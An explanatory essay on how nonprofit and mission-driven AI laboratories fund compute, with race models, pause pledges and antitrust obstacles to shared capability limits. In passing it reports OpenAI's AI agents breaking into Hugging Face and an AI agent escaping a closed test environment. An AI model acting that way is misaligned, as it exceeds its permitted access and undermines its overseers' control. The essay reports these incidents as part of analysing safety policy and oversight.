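Cloud and chip companies sometimes give a laboratory computing power instead of money. This costs them less than the list price if the machines would otherwise stand idle, and it gets researchers used to their products. Nvidia's $77 million contribution to Ai2's project for scientific AI is one of the largest that a nonprofit laboratory has announced. The National Science Foundation is adding $75 million.

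Companies can also use gifts to get work done on their own technology. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reported that Google was giving Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change. Google chose the model, although the work may well be good for climate science and Ai2 will release the code.

Microsoft made OpenAI a similar offer in 2016, when OpenAI was purely a charity. According to emails from Musk's lawsuit, the company offered $60 million of computing for $10 million. Microsoft at first wanted OpenAI to help promote its products, and Musk objected to looking like part of its marketing. Three years later, when OpenAI needed far more computing, Microsoft provided it as an investment. Suppliers will give away tens of millions of dollars of computing for goodwill and publicity, though a nonprofit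 can't pay salaries with those credits. So far, suppliers have wanted a financial stake before providing billions.

### Public money and public machines

Governments can give a laboratory money or let it use a public computer. LawZero has been promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars (a little over 200 million US dollars), an unusually large grant for a nonprofit AI laboratory. The Canadian news site BetaKit reported that LawZero would open an office in Berlin and build its computing capacity in Canada with two Canadian data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. Canada's AI minister said the investment would help ensure that AI was built "on Canadian terms".

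LawZero has said it chose the nonprofit form to protect itself from market and government pressure. The grant reduces its exposure to market pressure but makes it harder to stay independent of government. The two governments may never interfere with its research, but a new government in either country could lose interest in supporting it.

In the United States, NSF and Nvidia announced a $152 million award to Ai2 in August 2025. By May 2026, the laboratory was using a new cluster of Nvidia chips provided through the award outside Austin, Texas, GeekWire reported. The award averages about $30 million a year over five years, an amount Anthropic spends on compute in under seven hours.

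The US National AI Research Resource is meant to serve many researchers. In 2023, a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, or about $433 million a year. Anthropic now spends that annual amount on compute in about four days. The pilot that began in January 2024 was much smaller and relied on existing government computers and company donations, including $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Researchers submit a proposal and receive a limited amount of computing time. This suits a university group testing an idea, but a frontier developer needs thousands of chips to itself for months.

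Switzerland has gone further and trained a language model on a public machine. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released the model, Apertus, in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. They trained it on Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano with about 10,000 Nvidia chips. The largest training run used about 4,000 of them. The larger version of Apertus took roughly six million chip-hours, which would cost about $18 million at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. A government can easily afford that, and it is far less than the cost of a frontier run.

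Europe's largest machine for such work, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and cost around €500 million, including six years of operation. Scientists from many fields share it. Anthropic rents all of SpaceX's Memphis site, which has roughly nine times as many chips, although the types differ. The European Commission has proposed a €20 billion fund for several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It wants private investors to supply much of the capital, so a nonprofit using a gigafactory would again depend on the kind of funding it was trying to avoid.

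Some researchers and politicians want governments to jointly fund an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. CERN's member states pay in proportion to their national income and govern it together. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimated that a European-led version would cost roughly €30–35 billion in its first three years. That is several times CERN's budget, but less than Anthropic now spends on compute in one year.

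CERN is an imperfect model for reasons that have little to do with money. Its founding treaty excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. Governments could agree to this because a newly discovered particle has no direct commercial or military use. A powerful AI model has both, so member states would argue over who could copy it and whether to publish it at all. CERN also took 14 years from approving its largest collider to switching it on, and an AI laboratory that bought chips at that pace would be obsolete before it opened.

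Still, an international laboratory is the only one of these proposals that could plausibly pay for frontier compute without shareholders or a single rich patron. A large group of governments could afford €12 billion a year if they came to see AI as they see defence.

### Whether a rich foundation could pay for a laboratory

The OpenAI Foundation had $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025. A payout of 5% a year would be about $8.4 billion. Anthropic's May contract with SpaceX costs $15 billion a year, so the payout would cover less than seven months of that one contract.

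The same $8.4 billion is about 57 times what Ai2 spent in 2024. If Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, Anthropic was spending at about that rate in mid-2025. If so, the Foundation could fund a laboratory with roughly the budget a leading company had about a year earlier, and chips have become cheaper since then.

Borrowing would let the laboratory buy more chips with the same money. With $3 billion from the Foundation and a $7 billion loan, it could buy $10 billion of chips. The first year's loan payment would be about $1.65 billion, leaving more than $3.5 billion of the payout for electricity, staff and other expenses. The Foundation could also guarantee the loan, which would cost it nothing unless the laboratory failed to pay.

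Keeping a laboratory at the frontier would be much harder than starting one. Suppose the Foundation spent its capital as well, and the laboratory's annual bill started at $15 billion and rose 3.5-fold each year, in line with the cost of frontier training. Without investment gains, the whole $167 billion would run out in the third year. A foundation that wanted its laboratory to last would therefore have to let it fall behind or help it find customers.

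The Foundation would have to sell shares to pay for any of this because, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out, much of its wealth exists only on paper. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, raising $8.4 billion a year would require annual sales of only about 1% of the company, and employees have already sold several billion dollars of shares. A stock-market listing would make such sales easier.

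The greater obstacle is that an independent laboratory might compete with OpenAI. If that competition lowered the value of OpenAI's shares by 5%, the Foundation would lose as much as it had paid out that year. All but two of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be voting to fund a rival to a business they help run. The Foundation's purpose is broad enough to allow such a grant, but its directors would have to be unusually independent to make one.

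So far the Foundation has chosen other work. It granted only $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, so its current plans are far larger. OpenAI says the money will go to health research, making society more resilient to AI, and community programmes. Resilience work could include independent tests of AI models, but a laboratory that trained its own frontier models would be a much bigger step.

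A foundation with no stake in an AI company would not have this conflict of interest. Berger compared the expected $40 billion a year in new giving to the annual spending of four or five Gates Foundations. That implies the Gates Foundation spends $8 billion to $10 billion a year, about as much as a 5% payout from the OpenAI Foundation would provide. The Gates Foundation could afford a laboratory of the same size, but only by giving up nearly everything else it funds, including vaccines.

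### What nonprofits do below the frontier

Ai2's board has decided not to spend whatever it takes to keep up with frontier developers. Its chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to ask whether keeping pace was the best use of donors' money. Ali Farhadi, whom Ai2 paid about $2.1 million in 2024, left as chief executive in March 2026 because he wanted to work on extreme-scale models.

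Nonprofits can do much other work with the money they have. Redwood Research is much smaller than Ai2 and studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other organisation after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

| Laboratory | Money | Work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | Spent $145.4 million in 2024, its latest published accounts. All programmes for 2026 fully funded, with about $6.8 million more from Google in November | Open language models, research agents and models that understand video |
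| LawZero | $40 million at its launch in 2025, and up to 300 million Canadian dollars promised in September 2026 | A mathematical framework for a safer kind of AI |
| Redwood Research | A $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving | An investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach |

Ai2 publishes material that commercial developers usually keep private. At the end of November 2026, it released Olmicro, a set of five language models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models are small enough to run on a good laptop. Ai2 also released copies saved at many points during training, so researchers can see when an ability first appears or restart from an earlier point with a different method. The next day, it released a research agent with 4 billion parameters, described in Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*.

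Developers can still make progress with small models. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter version of Molmo 2 beat the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on important tests. It also estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into experiments rather than the final model. If a laboratory spends $100 million on such an effort and publishes everything, another could save up to $82 million by not repeating the experiments. The real saving would be smaller, since a different model usually needs some experiments of its own.

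LawZero's results so far are mostly theoretical. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a paper with a formal argument for the safety of "Scientist AI", the system it plans to build. Developing such an argument depends more on mathematicians than on computing power. Showing that a trained system behaves as the mathematics requires will take much more computing, so LawZero wants its own machines.

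### Access instead of ownership

A nonprofit can test whether a frontier model is dangerous without training one, because the developer has already paid for the training. A test may need only a few researchers and enough computing to query the model many thousands of times. Redwood's $36 million grant would pay for about eight hours of Anthropic's computing, but it can support a team that examines models costing hundreds of times as much to build and run. A nonprofit that tests models instead of training them also avoids making dangerous ones and has less reason to fear falling behind.

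The value of this work depends on the kind of access. Anybody can buy ordinary use of a model, but that doesn't show how a version without safeguards behaves or what happens inside the model. In 2024 the computer scientist Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit needs access to a model's inner workings and to information about how the developer built it. An investigator of a security breach also needs records of what the AI agents did, which only the company has.

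Developers can refuse outside testing. If they choose their own investigators, they can favour gentle ones or stop inviting those who publish embarrassing results. A law could give qualified outsiders a right of access, and a large customer such as a government could make access a condition of a contract. The OpenAI Foundation is better placed than most because its agreement with the company already gives it access. It could pay for a strong team of outside testers with far less than $8.4 billion a year, and without creating a competitor.

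Who funds the testers also matters. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how highly investors value those companies, since the expected wave of donations will come from their shares. A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic stock may sincerely want Anthropic's models tested, but a bad result would make that donor poorer. Testers would be more independent if part of their money came from governments, or from an endowment that had already sold its AI shares.

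Some safety research requires a laboratory to train its own models. Researchers who only have access to a finished commercial model cannot find out how different training data would have changed it, which is the sort of question Olmicro is meant to answer. LawZero wants to build a different kind of AI, so studying the existing kind can only partly help it. Neither laboratory needs to match frontier models to learn something useful, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only in models larger than they can afford to train.

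## Whether a mission can survive competition for compute

Ai2 and LawZero can keep to their purposes partly because neither tries to match the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic do, and they compete for compute with each other and with companies that have no mission body. A pessimist would expect that competition to erode any purpose that costs money, however carefully the founders designed the voting shares.

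### The pessimistic argument

The pessimist's case has five steps, and each rests on a premise that somebody could deny.

| Step | Premise |
|---|---|
| 1. A developer needs ever more compute to stay at the frontier. | Better ideas cannot make up for fewer chips. |
| 2. The money for compute has to come from investors. | Sales, gifts and loans bring in too little, or bring it in too late. |
| 3. Investors favour the developer from which they expect the most profit. | They care about little else, and the expected profits differ enough to sway them. |
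| 4. Spending on safety lowers expected profit. | Customers and staff do not reward it, and the developer would not pay for the harm it prevents. |
| 5. Careful developers therefore fall behind, and the least careful set the pace. | A modest handicap costs a developer its place, and rivals do not accept the same handicap. |

Even if every founder is sincere, the developers that spend least on safety get the most chips, and the others drop out or cut their own safety spending.

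Step 3 looks weaker since November 2026, when investors paid more than the advertised price for Anthropic's shares even though a trust elects most of its directors. Step 5 depends on the size of the handicap. Suppose a developer spends a tenth of its compute on safety work that does nothing for its models' abilities. Compute in frontier training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so a run 10% smaller than a rival's is as large as the rival's would have been

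ln(1/0.9) / ln(5) years earlier,

which is about 24 days. If weaker models also cost the developer revenue, so that its compute grew only 4.5-fold a year, it would lose another 24 days every year and be about ten weeks behind after two years. A single three-month delay to a release would cost it more time than that.

A developer can seemingly survive being somewhat behind its competitors. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models had become less competitive in practical quality by the third quarter of 2026, but the company's revenue rose 45% that quarter.

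But a small lead could become more valuable as AI does more of the work of building the next AI (recursive self-improvement). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If that is right, 24 days might eventually matter a great deal.

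### How a nonprofit can outlast companies

Economic research on industries that contain both nonprofits and companies suggests the opposite. *Nonprofit Production and Competition* (Lakdawalla and Philipson, 1998) distinguishes what a founder wants from the legal status the founder chooses. Some founders value output for itself, as a doctor might value treating one more patient. A later paper on the same theory, *The nonprofit sector and industry performance* (2005), treats nonprofits as for-profit firms with lower costs.

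Let p be the price, q the quantity produced and C(q) what it costs to produce. A profit-seeker maximises pq − C(q). If each unit is also worth an amount a to the founder for its own sake, the founder maximises

pq − C(q) + aq = pq − [C(q) − aq],

which is what a profit-seeker would do if every unit cost a less to make.

Suppose producing q units costs C(q) = 50 + q²/2. Average cost is lowest at 10 units, where it equals 10, so companies leave if the price stays below 10. A founder for whom a is 2 is willing to carry on until the price falls to 8. At a price of 10, this founder makes 12 units at an average cost of about 10.17. Philipson and Lakdawalla (2001), in *Medical Care Output and Productivity in the Nonprofit Sector*, accordingly link nonprofit production to larger scale and higher measured costs. A nonprofit that looks inefficient may simply be producing more than a company would.

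So companies come and go as demand changes, while the devoted producers stay. According to the 2005 paper, an industry with nonprofits responds to change just as a for-profit one would, and rules favouring nonprofits may make little difference to the industry overall. By the same reasoning, a careful nonprofit at the frontier might treat its own customers better without changing how other developers behave.

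A devoted founder still needs money to cover losses. At a price of 8, the founder in the example sells 10 units for 80 but spends 100 making them, so someone has to supply the other 20. A nursing home might cover a gap like this with gifts and its tax exemption. A nonprofit frontier developer's gap would run to billions of dollars and grow each year, and the developer could not sell shares to fill it. When capital is that scarce, the producer that promises investors the highest return expands fastest, and the devoted one runs out of cash while still willing to continue.

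The result also assumes that the mission calls for more output. Suppose the founder instead spends 1 per unit on safety that no buyer pays for. At a price of 10, the founder loses at least 9.5, while a company that skips the spending breaks even. The theory is therefore more encouraging for a mission to bring AI to more people than for a mission to release it carefully.

Lakdawalla and Philipson's predictions about who chooses nonprofit status are mostly unfavourable too. A founder who chooses it gives up the profits a company could have made, so they expect more nonprofits in industries with many firms, where competition has removed those profits. Frontier AI has few firms, and investors expect enormous profits from them. Lakdawalla and Philipson also expect more nonprofits where producers cut their costs quickly through experience, which does fit AI. Data on long-term care in American states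 from 1989 to 1994 supported their predictions, but far less money is at stake in that business.

### Whether safety sells

Step 4 of the pessimist's case fails if customers or recruits reward a developer for being careful. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that something similar sometimes happens with customers.

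This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and nobody seems to have tested it independently. It is more plausible for recruits than for customers, because recruits are scarce and can see the work from inside. Business customers will pay for a model that follows instructions and keeps their data private, but they have less reason to pay for precautions that protect strangers.

Anthropic's critics also think its reputation is valuable. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before the company's shares began trading, accuses it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. If the critics are right, a reputation for being careful benefits the company, though actual care may not.

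Both leading developers report that some precautions have lost them money or time. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". Both companies look good in their own accounts. But if the accounts are accurate, safety was a net commercial loss on those occasions, and both developers still stayed at the frontier.

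### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI, in which teams can gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a randomly assigned ability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and the winner's s is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

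A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each rival, where e stands for enmity. A team values a rival's safe win as much as its own when e is 0, and gains nothing from it when e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. A team that raises its precautions by a small amount h gains h/n, because it wins one race in n and is a little safer when it does. It also lowers its chance of winning by h/μ, and each lost win costs it es. The gain and the loss balance when

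s = μ/(ne),

up to the maximum of 1. More rivals or more enmity therefore mean less precaution. A larger μ means more, because ability then decides more races and cutting corners decides fewer.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ and e are both 1.

| Number of teams | No team knows any abilities | Each team knows its own ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

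*Racing to the precipice* calls the effect of information surprising. A team that knows it is weak drops most of its precautions, since that is its only chance of winning, and stronger teams must then be less careful to stay ahead. If everyone also knows everyone else's ability, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. When enmity between teams (e) is 1, a lead of 0.1 over the second team allows a precaution level of just 0.1, so close races are the most dangerous.

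A mission could help by reducing enmity (e), which is how much a team minds a rival winning. In a race without information, halving e removes the danger with two teams and reduces it from 80% to 60% with five. Shareholders of one developer usually gain nothing when another succeeds, so they push e towards 1. People who cannot take the profits lose less by coming second, though pride and ambition can raise e just as well.

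The model can also be used to work out the effect of one wholly careful team, a case that Armstrong and colleagues did not publish. In this case, one team takes full precautions whatever the others do, μ and e stay at 1 for its rivals, and no team knows its own ability or anyone else's. Against one rival, the careful team wins a third of the races. The rival sets s at about 0.82, and the chance of disaster is about 12%, compared with 50% if both teams had been selfish. But if the careful team had stayed out, the rival would have had nobody to beat and so no reason to take any risk.

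In the model, the careful team wins fewer than 4% of races against two selfish rivals, and the chance of disaster is about 50%, almost the same as if the team had never entered. This supports the pessimist on survival and raises the question of whether a careful team should join the race at all. Amodei would reply that careful developers publish safety methods that others adopt and help governments write better rules. The model includes neither effect, and it assumes that one winner takes everything, which has not been true of the market so far.

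### How earlier promises have fared

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. This amounts to acting as if OpenAI didn't mind which project succeeded. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would have to decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, at a time when it would have the most to lose by saying yes.

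Nothing suggests that OpenAI has ever invoked its promise to stop competing. In a later statement of principles, OpenAI makes a much weaker promise, saying it expects to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" at times to solve serious safety problems before going further. It also says it will be open about when and why its principles change.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. It reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with weaker protections would set the pace. In his November essay, Amodei adds that a general pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

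This reasoning is step 5 of the pessimist's argument, adopted as company policy. It may well be correct, and the race model gives it some support. But any developer can use it whenever pausing becomes hard, so a promise that allows this exception reassures outsiders only when it is easy to keep. OpenAI's September pause is a counterexample, because the company stopped for a time without waiting for its rivals.

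The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns and does research on AI risk, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement yet "races to build it first", has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and "is not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* reports more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for work on contracts that cannot cover everything, the idea behind non-contractible quality. Others founded or co-founded other AI companies, so not all signatories are disinterested.

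Amodei gives the company's side in his November essay, conceding that staying ahead speeds up the whole field and that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but arguing that its record shows the strategy was right overall. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether the other developers would have been more reckless without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

### Agreeing on limits

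Both companies now say that rivals should slow down together. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

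The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text; lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Constantin points out that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty for breaking the rules.

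Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores over time and offered to collaborate, but described three drawbacks. The measure misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could easily game it, and a limit on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. A developer could stay under the limit with a model that is mediocre at predicting text, then train it into a very capable agent.

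Such limits also require rivals to reveal how capable they are, which is dangerous in the race model. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that publishing the scores gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The danger in the model comes from knowing a rival's ability without being able to rely on its precautions, so an agreement that let each side verify the other's safety work would not create the same danger.

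Outside evaluators could do the verifying without passing secrets between companies. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators access like an employee's, and the company has begun working with them. However, they may not be free to publish all their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, a nonprofit, found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the fact that there were redactions. Rivals deciding whether to slow down would have to trust METR about the evidence they couldn't see.

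Antitrust law is another obstacle because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

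The subscribers will probably need more than public statements, since companies usually don't break the law by independently making similar choices. That favours a version of the proposal in which each developer adopts the same limits independently. But any developer could then abandon them, and a firm agreement to prevent this is legally riskier. Even a good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

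Two AI charities that agreed to slow down would face much the same antitrust risk as two companies. Philipson and Posner (2006) explain in *Antitrust in the Not-For-Profit Sector* that American antitrust law generally treats nonprofits and companies alike, and they think it should. An altruistic producer also benefits from market power, for example because higher prices give it more money for its cause.

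### If the law bound every developer

A government can impose rules that competitors may not be able to agree on safely among themselves. OpenAI has called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Amodei wants a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unenthusiastic response to his proposals outside Anthropic.

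Under such a law, legal form would matter less for anything inspectors could check. If every developer has to run the same tests, a nonprofit that runs them is at no disadvantage to a company that would rather skip them. The law would also apply to the profit-seekers at the margin. In Lakdawalla and Philipson's theory, a single careful nonprofit doesn't change how those firms behave. Legal form would still matter for what inspectors couldn't check, such as whether researchers look hard for a problem that the required tests would miss.

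A legal limit on capability would also make nonprofit developers more affordable. Suppose the law barred every developer from building models more capable than those that cost $10 billion to train today. If chips kept improving 1.49-fold a year, the same training run would cost about $1.4 billion after five years, which a large foundation could afford. Nonprofits could then return to the frontier, though the limit would also have reduced the public's need for them there.

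Until such a law exists, a mission body may have its greatest effect on the company's lobbying. A developer's directors decide whether it supports rules that bind the developer itself or only rules that burden its rivals, and *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of lobbying for the latter. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could choose directors who would insist on supporting rules that bind Anthropic itself. This would require no compute and no competitor's agreement.
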